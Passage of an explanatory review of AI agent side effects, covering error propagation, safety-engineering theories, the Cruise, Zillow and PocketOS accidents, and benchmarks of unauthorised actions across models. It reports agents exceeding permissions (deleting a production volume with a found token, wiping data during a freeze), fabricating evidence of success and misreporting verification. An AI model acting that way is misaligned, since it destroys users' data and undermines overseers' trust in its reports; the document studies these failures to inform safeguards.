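The model comes close to the true share of wrong steps, but this is a weak test, because both figures come from the same runs. It badly underestimates how often a run has no errors. For a command-line run of 25 steps, a typical length, it gives a $0.947^{25}$ = 26% chance of no errors, but 55% of the runs had none. Errors are evidently concentrated in certain runs, probably because some tasks are much harder than others. If so, a wrong step is partly a sign that the agent was already having difficulty. Rahman and colleagues write that one wrong step makes the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, but some of that increase must come from differences between tasks.

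A streak of about two wrong steps can ruin a run, because an agent can go back to making correct steps without repairing the damage. The reservoir agent, for example, did only one thing wrong. Nearly 70% of the runs with at least one mistake ended in failure, and in about 84% of the failed command-line and software-repair runs, the last step looked correct.

### Contrary evidence that nobody used

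An agent that misses its mistake may get another chance to catch it later, when it sees something that contradicts the mistaken belief. Wang, Wen and colleagues (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) looked for such chances in 95 failed runs, nearly all by systems in which several language models share the work. For each run, they recorded where the error behind the failure began and whether anything contradicted it before the run ended.

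The error began a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, contrary evidence appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually the agents didn't mention it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued as before. In one of these runs, an agent responsible for checking the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

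Something raised an alarm in 31% of the runs, but even then the agents never fully removed the error. They usually made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a run from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company's chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up. Then it sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Nobody restored the account's name, so the run left a side effect as well as an unfinished task.

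These percentages are less reliable than Rahman's, because the language model Claude did all the annotation and Wang and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human annotators. They did compare its results with existing human labels for 88 of the runs, but those labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which may not be where the error began. Claude's answer was within one step of the human label in 59% of cases. The study also provides little evidence about harm to outsiders, because in 92 of the 95 runs the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system.

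Wang and colleagues examined only failures, so we cannot tell from their figures whether successful agents make better use of contrary evidence. Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found signs of error about equally often, in 74% and 72% of runs respectively. But agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, while they did so before it was too late to recover in 37% of the failed runs. This comparison is the best evidence that ignoring such signs matters, although the failed runs may also have involved harder tasks.

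### Why reviewers miss these mistakes

An engineer who reviewed the reservoir agent's calculations would have confirmed that 2.5 is less than 6. Reviewers tend to check whether each step follows from the one before, so they can miss a wrong premise when the later steps are valid. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) describes a group of agents planning a trip, in which one agent recorded the price of one night's lodging as the price of two. Later checks repeated the wrong figure. One of them corrected an arithmetic error elsewhere in the budget but left the lodging total unchanged.

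The mistake is also far from where people look for it. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs and had computer science graduate students read them in full and mark the error responsible for each failure. That error came a median of 48 steps before the end. When two students read the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The students knew that the run had failed and could take their time, unlike someone supervising an agent as it works. Rahman's annotators agreed more often, but the runs they read were much shorter, averaging about 30 steps instead of 156.

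Language models do no better as reviewers. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best result was 27% on software repair tasks and 32% on command-line tasks. When answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct, the best models were right about half the time. The models were also unreliable at the easier task of judging whether a run had failed. In software repair, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed two thirds of the failures.

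Catching a mistake while the agent is still working is harder still. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read unfinished runs and predict whether each was already beyond recovery. It detected 18% of the runs that were when it knew only the task's name, and 29% when it also knew the task's main requirements. In fewer than 9% of failures did it warn before the run became unrecoverable. Knowing the requirements helped most when the agent had neglected one of them, because such a run looks normal to anyone who doesn't know what the agent was supposed to do. Agents can also mislead their reviewers. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on evidence it had made up, usually after the run was beyond recovery.

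Training can improve a reviewer. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on their human labels, and it found the first mistake in an attempt more accurately than the much larger models did. When they used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task, success on one set of command-line tasks rose from 82% to 90%. But Scout chose after the attempts were over, which works in a test environment because the engineer can throw away the bad ones. On a real computer, the agent would have deleted the experiment before Scout read the first step.

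## Fifth view: missing safeguards turn errors into harm

Scout would have read the run too late to save the experiment. Keeping deleted files on the computer for two days would have saved it, even if nobody had found the mistake. According to the fifth view, agents will always make errors of every kind, so the harm from an error depends on how fast the agent acts, how tightly the things around it are connected, and whether anyone can stop or undo its actions.

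A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 important actions a year and 1% of them are wrong. Three safeguards stand between each action and the outside world, and each stops 90% of the errors that reach it. If the safeguards fail independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three, which means one accident every ten years. Halving the agent's error rate would lengthen the interval to twenty years, while adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality would lengthen it to a hundred.

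### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that adding safeguards could work so well. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will inevitably have accidents because of how their parts fit together. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways the operators can't follow, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies his theory to AI.

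Suppose the reservoir's flood alarm draws its power from the turbines. A storm washes branches into the turbines and stops them, so the alarm goes silent just when the town needs it. The turbines' shutdown mechanism and the alarm both worked as designed, but the system is complex because the two were connected in a way nobody had thought of. If the water reaches the town in twenty minutes, the system is also tightly coupled, because the operators do not have time to work out why the alarm is silent.

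Perrow thought that large organisations could not avoid both tight coupling and complexity at once. Giving local staff more freedom loosens the coupling but makes the organisation more complex, and central control does the reverse. Safeguards can also add complexity. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which further confused the operators.

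Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident. These organisations put safety first, train constantly, and let the people on the spot make decisions within a strong common culture. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories by looking at how organisations change over time. A good safety record makes people complacent, and their habits drift from the written procedures. The drift does no visible harm until an emergency requires everyone to work closely together again.

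Drift matters to the calculation above because it can weaken several safeguards at once. Let $N$ be the number of actions, $e$ the error rate, $k$ the number of safeguards and $q$ the share of errors that each one lets through. Let $c$ be the share of errors that pass all the safeguards for some common reason. The expected number of accidents is then

$$A = N e\,\big[\,c + (1-c)\,q^k\,\big]$$

With $c$ = 0, this gives the 0.1 accidents a year calculated above. With $c$ = 0.05, it gives 5.1 a year, about fifty times as many. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would only reduce this to 5.0 a year, while halving the agent's error rate would halve the number of accidents. So the case for adding safeguards rather than improving the agent depends on whether the safeguards fail independently.

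### Leveson's failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects Perrow's conclusion that such accidents are inevitable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and keeps a model of its current state. Safety means keeping the process within certain limits. Control can fail because the controller omits a necessary action, takes a dangerous one, acts at the wrong time, or stops too early or too late.

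This kind of accident can happen even when no part is broken. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, and investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a false signal from its legs. The legs probably jolted as they unfolded, and the software registered the jolt as a landing and shut down the engines some 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both worked as their designers had specified.

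In Leveson's terms, the reservoir company needed to keep the river at the bridge below 1.8 metres. It gave the agent control of the gates but no feedback from the bridge, so no part of the system enforced the limit. The flood happened on that day because the agent confused feet with metres, but without that feedback any similar mistake could have caused one.

Leveson's theory also applies to managers, who control engineers, and to regulators, who control companies. Both need accurate feedback from the level below. Her theory is compatible with the first view, since a controller's wrong model of the process is one of the causes she looks for. She would also ask why the company let an unchecked model operate the gates.

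### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safeguards in deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar ideas to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people should put most defences outside a model instead of relying on its training. Whether an action is harmful often depends on facts that the model doesn't have. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, but an email filter or a browser that blocks fake websites can still protect the recipient.

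They also think that requiring human approval for every action is a poor general solution, because people either approve without looking or lose business to competitors who skip the check. They prefer methods from older branches of engineering. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. A circuit breaker halts the system when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Stock exchanges added new circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires.

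Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such measures largely out of self-interest, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. They cite driverless cars, where Waymo had a cautious safety culture and did well, while Cruise and Uber were less careful and failed. They believe safety contributed to the difference, but they compare only four companies. They concede that market pressure worked less well on social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product. In a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

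They write that an AI system would have to prove itself on minor tasks long before anyone gave it access to important ones. This assumes that people know what they have given it access to, but in one of the three accidents below, they didn't know.

### A robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured but survived. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the car, commissioned one report from the engineering firm Exponent and another from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. Exponent's report is heavily redacted, and Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

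The empty car was pulling away from a traffic light as the woman crossed ahead of it against the signal. Its software predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, and the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in the lane. She got out of the lane, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the next one, where a Nissan driven by a person hit her. Almost two seconds before the impact, the car's forecasts had put the woman and the Nissan on paths that could meet, but its software didn't account for a collision between them.

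The woman came off the Nissan and into the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. If the car had braked at once, it would have missed her. Instead, it sent the brake command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

At that moment, the car's software had wrongly registered a side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car was also wrong about the woman's position and its own. Its goal after a collision was to reach a "minimal risk condition", which here meant pulling over and stopping out of traffic. This plan covered only the next few seconds and at most 100 feet. The car inferred from the supposed side impact that it could safely pull over, and it started moving again about a twentieth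 of a second after stopping.

Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. It reached 7.7 miles per hour and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Cruise lacked a safeguard requiring the car to stay where it was after hitting something until a person had looked. Koopman suspects that Cruise wanted its cars to move off quickly because the city had criticised it for stranded cars blocking traffic.

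A pause would probably have prevented the dragging, since the remote assistants saw on slightly delayed video that the woman had landed on the hood. But this isn't certain, because the assistants described the accident as a minor collision, which is why Cruise first classed it as one.

Control also failed at the higher levels that Leveson describes. Cruise kept the rest of its fleet on the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could have stopped the cars, but it says Cruise didn't mention the dragging when they met the next day. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges that the DMV gave this omission as one of its reasons.

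### Zillow's forecasts

Zillow Offers bought homes from people who wanted a quick sale, renovated them, and resold them. An algorithm helped set the offers, but people ran the programme, so it was not fully automatic. The company closed it on 2 November 2021, after three and a half years.

On that day's earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) explained what had gone wrong. The programme depended on the belief that Zillow could forecast home prices three to six months ahead, a belief the company had tested on historical data and in many simulations. Its goal was to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold. It also wanted to grow, because the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale. The forecasts covered the time Zillow expected to own the homes, so its horizon was about right. Zillow inferred from the forecasts that its offers were safe, and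 it bought homes on that basis.

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. Shortages of builders and materials delayed renovations, so Zillow had to hold homes for longer and predict prices further ahead. Zillow Group (2021) reported that it had reduced the value of its homes by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. It also planned to cut a quarter of its staff, more than 1,600 people. The trading losses were a failure at the programme's own task, but the job losses were a side effect that probably fell mostly on people who had never set a price.

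Whether an accident is fast depends on how quickly anyone can learn that something is wrong. By that measure, even house purchases can go wrong fast, though they take much longer than a car crash. Zillow was buying about 105 homes a day. At that rate, it would buy between 9,700 and 19,400 more homes in the three to six months before it could resell the first.

Zillow lacked a rule that cut home purchases whenever results left its target range, in either direction. In the second quarter of 2021, it made a profit of 5.76% on the homes it sold, almost three times its own limit. The size of the profit was a warning that its forecasts had been badly wrong, though in the company's favour. By the fourth quarter, Zillow expected a loss of 5% to 7%. The rule would have taken effect before much of the damage.

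Investors who sued Zillow offer a competing explanation. They allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors, under a programme called "Project Ketchup". The court's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarises the investors' claims but does not rule on whether they are true. Overpaying by 7% could by itself turn a break-even sale into a loss as large as the worst that Zillow expected. If the allegation is true, much of the fault would lie with the goal of growing fast, and the people who might have checked the algorithm would have made its errors more expensive.

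Chief executive Rich Barton blamed the forecasts, saying in Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) that the company could not predict prices accurately enough to make the business safe. Both sides had an interest in their own account, and the publicly available figures are consistent with either.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deleted database and backups mentioned at the start belonged to PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the accident to 24 April 2026. PocketOS and Railway, which hosted its data, both published accounts. PocketOS's account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane.

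The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It had a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When it found that some login details didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that it apparently believed belonged only to the staging copy. Its rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that it considered any consequence beyond fixing the mismatch.

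The agent didn't have permission to delete the volume, so it looked for a way to get it and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the live database and the backups that PocketOS could see were gone.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This answer is the evidence about what the agent believed. Williams and Yampolskiy advise scepticism about such explanations, because people too can give confident but false reasons for their own actions. The answer fits the agent's actions, but a model asked to explain a disaster may produce one that fits regardless of the real cause.

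The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote his account before anyone knew whether the data could be saved. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered all of it from separate copies. The recovery could not undo the disruption to the rental firms that day.

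Several safeguards were missing. The command required no confirmation, and the token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but a deletion by direct command took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to such commands.

As in the previous case, an agent in July 2025 was able to do what its user had forbidden. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes how the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes.

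### Which single correction would have been enough

Each of the five views implies a different repair. The table shows each repair on its own, with everything else unchanged. For the Cruise case, it covers only the dragging.

| Correction | Cruise | Zillow | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate world model | Enough | Enough, but probably unattainable | Enough |
| Better objective | Enough only if the car had also allowed for doubt | Would have reduced the loss if growth drove the offers | Not enough: the rules already forbade it |
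| Different planning horizon | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Noticing the mistake from evidence at hand | Enough | Would have reduced the loss | Enough |
| Safeguard | Probably enough: wait for a person | Would have reduced the loss: stop buying when forecasts fail | Nearly enough: 48 hours to undo |

An accurate world model would have prevented all three accidents, but this is weaker evidence for the first view than it seems, because any system that causes an outcome its own goals count as bad must have failed to predict it. It is more useful to ask whether anybody could have supplied the accurate model. The PocketOS agent could have looked up which environment the volume belonged to. In Zillow's case, Barton thought it would be naive to expect no more surprises in house prices.

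The second view also helps explain the Cruise accident. A heavier penalty for hurting people could have kept the car from moving, unless its software put the chance that somebody was underneath at zero. Suppose that dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then have stayed put if there was more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody was there. It had just hit an object that its software treated as a possible person, and it had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away. With that penalty and a sensible estimate of its own uncertainty, it would not have moved.

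Two of the accidents also support the fourth view. A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. At PocketOS, the agent could have avoided its mistake by reading Railway's documentation.

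The third view explains the least. The car and the coding agent did their damage within seconds, so planning further ahead would have made no difference. Zillow suffered from the delay between buying a home and learning its sale price, but a longer horizon would have made prices harder to forecast. Selling homes sooner would have helped, though it would have meant changing the business as well as the plan.

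Any one of several corrections would have been enough to prevent the Cruise accident, and the same is true of PocketOS. It is therefore more useful to ask which correction would also prevent the next accident than to look for a single true cause. Teaching the Cruise car to recognise a person under its wheels would deal with that case, but making it wait would also help with a trapped cyclist or a leaking fuel tank. The fifth view's main advantage is its focus on safeguards that work across different errors.

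However, the choice of accidents favours the fifth view, because all three had a definite moment or quarter when someone could have stopped them, and people noticed the damage. The doctors in the health programme that counted costs were also a safeguard, but they corrected little of its bias. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. A safeguard works poorly when the people who operate it see nothing wrong or have reason to ignore what they see.

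Safeguards also have drawbacks. If Zillow had bought only as many homes as it sold, it would have limited its losses, but it could not have grown to the size at which it expected to make a profit. A car that waits for help after every bump will block streets more often. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) lists competitive pressure, fast operation and complexity among the conditions that make accidents more likely. Companies under competitive pressure may drop the safeguards that slow them down.

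### Errors that nobody planned for

The main objection to the fifth view is that engineers design safeguards for the errors they know about, and a new kind of agent makes new kinds of error. For example, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* (Abdelwahab) describes Railway's 48-hour delay as protection against late-night mistakes and misplaced clicks. People usually make such slips on the website, where Railway also checked that they had the right to delete anything. The coding agent used a direct command, which went through none of these checks.

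A safeguard can also cause harm itself. The manoeuvre that dragged the woman in San Francisco was a safety feature. Arnold and Toner describe a hypothetical case in which driverless taxis learn to brake whenever they detect a human face near the windshield. This works well until buses start carrying advertisements for a tour with Bruce Springsteen's face on them, and the taxis brake suddenly beside the buses, causing thousands of collisions. Engineers also cannot foresee every situation. Even after the San Francisco accident, Cruise's staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to have kept track of the woman through that crash.

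Defenders of the fifth view reply that the best safeguards work without identifying the error. For example, while the Cruise car was dragging the woman, one of its wheels began to spin because her body was resisting the motion. The software detected that the car was not moving as it should and slowed it to a stop, although it never recognised that a person was there. Without this check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet instead of 20. A delay before deletion is similarly general, because it works whether the command came from a tired engineer, a mistaken agent or a thief.

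The agent's reason for deleting the volume was new, but Railway could already have known about the gap that allowed the deletion, which also supports the reply. A thread on its support forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), concerns a customer who lost a database through the same direct command on 13 April, eleven days before the accident at PocketOS. A member of staff explained that the 48-hour delay applied only to the website.

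General safeguards still need something to measure and a limit for it. A spinning wheel is easy to detect, and a computer can delay a deletion because it is a distinct event. At the reservoir, the float switch at the bridge would work whatever mistake had led the agent to release too much water. The fish have no such protection until somebody decides that the riverbed must stay wet and puts a gauge there, and the silt builds up too slowly to trigger an automatic cutoff.

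## Do more capable systems cause fewer side effects?

If the agent stopped confusing feet with metres, the town below the reservoir would need its float switch less, but it is disputed whether better models will make side effects rarer. If side effects come mainly from a faulty picture of the world, as the first view holds, they should become rarer as agents learn to predict more accurately. They should also become rarer under the fourth view, which blames unnoticed mistakes, because a more capable agent makes fewer mistakes and catches more of them. Under the second view, which blames the agent's goals, greater capability should not help and may make things worse, as Pan and colleagues found with some of the agents they trained.

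The other two views don't lead to a firm prediction about whether more capable systems cause fewer side effects. A more capable agent may still plan over the wrong time horizon, and the harm from its errors still depends on what people let it do.

The dispute is partly about whether to count harm per task or total harm. An agent can do less harm per task and still do more in total if people give it more tasks. Nearly all the tests below measure harm per task.

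### Office work with a list of permitted actions

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABENCH, a test of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised. Any other change the agent successfully makes, such as sending a message, moving a meeting or commenting on a ticket, counts as an unauthorised write. The only exception that applies to every task is that an agent may mark an email as read if it has also dealt with that email. A program compares the agent's actions with the list, so nobody has to judge individual runs.

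In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a technical fault, and the company's ticket system has an open ticket about the same complaint. Four of the eleven models tested replied to the client and then commented on the ticket. A test that checked only for the reply would have counted these runs as successes. Other tasks are ambiguous, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two messages from Alice have that subject. The researchers had instructed all the models to ask a short question in such cases, so they counted any change made before asking as unauthorised.

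Each model attempted each task once, which gave 2,211 runs. Agents made unauthorised writes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs counted as meeting the user's goal. The second group includes every run on an ambiguous task, even when the agent guessed, because those tasks have no goal for the program to check. Only 4.1% of successful runs on the 156 clear tasks included an unauthorised write, while the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on the 45 ambiguous ones.

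Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised writes in 5.5% of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%. Across all eleven models, the rate of unauthorised writes had almost no correlation with the rate of task success (about 0.07). For example, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. However, every model succeeded at least 85% of the time, so the tasks were too easy to show much about differences in skill.

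Three companies had both a larger and a smaller model in the test, which allows a rough comparison by size.

| Model | Met the goal | Unauthorised writes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |

The larger model overstepped much less in two of the three pairs, but it also met the goal less often in all three. Caution explains part of the lower success rate, at least for Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 17.3% of the clear tasks by asking an unnecessary question, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

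The researchers also told three of the models to stop and ask before sending anything outside the company or changing something the user hadn't named. On 115 of the riskier tasks, this instruction cut unauthorised writes by 52% to 71% and lowered the completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. The models' ability hadn't changed, so much of the original overstepping must have come from a readiness to act rather than a lack of skill.

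An unauthorised write is not necessarily harmful, and the extra comment on the ticket might have been welcome. Counting only changes visible to outsiders lowers the rate to 7.6%. Three people judged 106 of the possible actions without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those.

### Vague instructions about live systems

Ambiguity causes more damage when the agent is running a company's computers. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 69 routine operations, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. Each instruction had 32 versions, all with the same correct action. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay on one contained system or spread through a shared one. The agents worked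 without human approval.

Depending on the agent, 27% to 46% of all runs ended with a change to the wrong thing or a larger change than the task required. The main cause was an unclear target. Among runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were entirely correct when the instruction named the target exactly, but only 8.6% were when it used a phrase like "the old one" that matched several candidates. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate from what they found on the system instead of asking which one the user meant.

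The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread. This gives little reason to expect agents to become careful by themselves when the stakes are high. But the experiment used only three models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, and signalled the stakes only through the wording of the instruction. Stronger models may respond more to the stakes.

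### Harmless requests that lead to harm

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for requests that lead an agent to cause harm. They had a language model slightly reword requests for ordinary computer tasks, run an agent on them, study what the agent did, and reword them again, up to ten times. The requests had to remain realistic and could not ask for the harm. In one case, a user wanted an account with restricted access to a computer. The agent set up the account but also switched on password login for everybody, which made the whole machine easier to break into.

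Jones and colleagues counted harm only if the agent had deliberately worked towards the harmful result, usually because it misunderstood what the user wanted. They excluded ordinary mistakes, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, because they expect better models to make fewer of these anyway. When an agent wrote out its reasoning, they used it to distinguish deliberate actions from mistakes, though they acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. Their results therefore leave out much of the harm that, according to the first and fourth views, greater capability should prevent.

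The remaining harm was not less common in the larger model. The method produced harm from Claude Haiku 4.5 for 72.5% of the starting requests about the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. For the larger Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 85.0% and 86.7%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Opus, because the researchers removed tasks that led to harm even in their original wording from Haiku's set but not from Opus's. An automatic judge produced all these figures, and people who checked a sample of the harms it reported confirmed about four in five.

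Jones and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using 117 requests that people had already confirmed led one of the Claude models to do harm. They gave each request three times to each of three versions of OpenCUA, a family of open models. The version with 7 billion parameters did harm at least once on 47.0% of the requests, the 32-billion version on 43.6%, and the 72-billion version on 53.8%.

However, there are signs that newer generations cause less harm. On the requests that had led Haiku to do the worst damage, Opus 4.5 did harm in 93.3% of the operating-system cases and 90.0% of the others. Its successor, Opus 4.6, did harm in 80% and 70%. The researchers checked the two models' results in different ways, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. When people reviewed the Opus 4.5 cases, they confirmed harm in only 56.7% and 80.0%.

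### Tasks on which agents had already failed

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, used a similar method to build a fixed test for newer models. They started with 200 tasks that each require a short command-line program and already have a test of whether the program works. A language model then made small changes to the requests and wrote a second test for each new version, to detect one particular harm. The researchers kept a version only if an agent both completed the task and caused the harm. From the 1,046 versions that remained, they chose the 150 that two language models rated highest for quality.

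In one task, the user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and numbers the lines. The added sentence requires that running the script twice not add the same contents twice. The agent met this requirement by emptying the first file. The merged file was correct, but the user lost the contents of the first file, which nobody had asked the agent to change.

Chen and colleagues gave these tasks to four models that had not been used to build the test. On average, the models completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the designated harm.

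These percentages do not show how often agents do harm in everyday work. If an agent does harm in 1% of its ordinary tasks and a researcher builds a test entirely from such tasks, the agent will do harm in most of the test. Chen and colleagues selected for harm even more strongly, because they also reworded the requests until harm occurred. The harms are also open to some dispute. People reviewed 25 of the 150 tasks and judged 84% of those 25 valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm was unintended and the test detected it correctly.

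The test is more useful for comparing models on the same tasks.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it and did the harm | Completed it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5-Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

The newer model did less harm in both families. The drop of almost 16 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop of 3 points between the GPT models is about half its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

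The choice of tasks may also make the newer models look safer than they are. Chen and colleagues chose tasks that older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-Mini, had failed on. A newer model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would do better on these tasks without being any safer. To rule this out, someone would have to find requests that Opus 5 fails on and then try them on Opus 4.8.

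### Four releases of one model family

OpenAI tests its models for destructive actions before release, so we can follow one model family from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra. Because the tests change between releases, the results don't form a single series, but each release can be compared with the one before.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 was better than earlier versions at preserving a user's work. When asked to undo changes after a long session, it was much better than GPT-5.4 at undoing only its own. OpenAI had trained it specifically to do this. The company also had both models continue recorded coding sessions from its own offices, and used another AI program to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, though nearly always at a low grade. It sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code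 it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question. Both models reached grade 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached grade 4.

The next release was slightly worse at preserving users' work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the fastest and cheapest. The test measures whether a model can complete its task without overwriting changes the user has made to the files it is working on.

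| Model | Preserved the user's changes | Preserved them and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Among the GPT-5.6 models, the more capable ones did better on both measures. But Sol preserved the user's changes less often than GPT-5.5 did. This may be partly because OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, but trained GPT-5.6 to work more independently without them. In separate coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 also went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

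GPT-6 Astra reversed the trend. In realistic tests of web browsing and office work, OpenAI found that it was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions, take more access than it needed or get around controls.

Each of the four releases was more capable than the last, but their side effects did not fall steadily. Results from other developers' models are similar. Larger and newer models often do less harm per task, but there are exceptions, and the harm can differ severalfold between models of similar ability. What a developer trains a model to do and how cautious its instructions are seem to matter at least as much as its general ability. The first and fourth views are therefore right that progress is possible, but better predictions or fewer slips don't guarantee it.

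### Consistent errors and random ones

The harm an agent causes depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as the number. Consistent errors are easier to catch in testing, but they keep doing the same damage until somebody corrects them. An agent that errs at random may pass a test and cause an accident the next day. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of error becomes more common as models improve.

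They ran each model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts. Let $X$ be the result of a run, $t$ the correct result and $m$ the average of all the runs. Then

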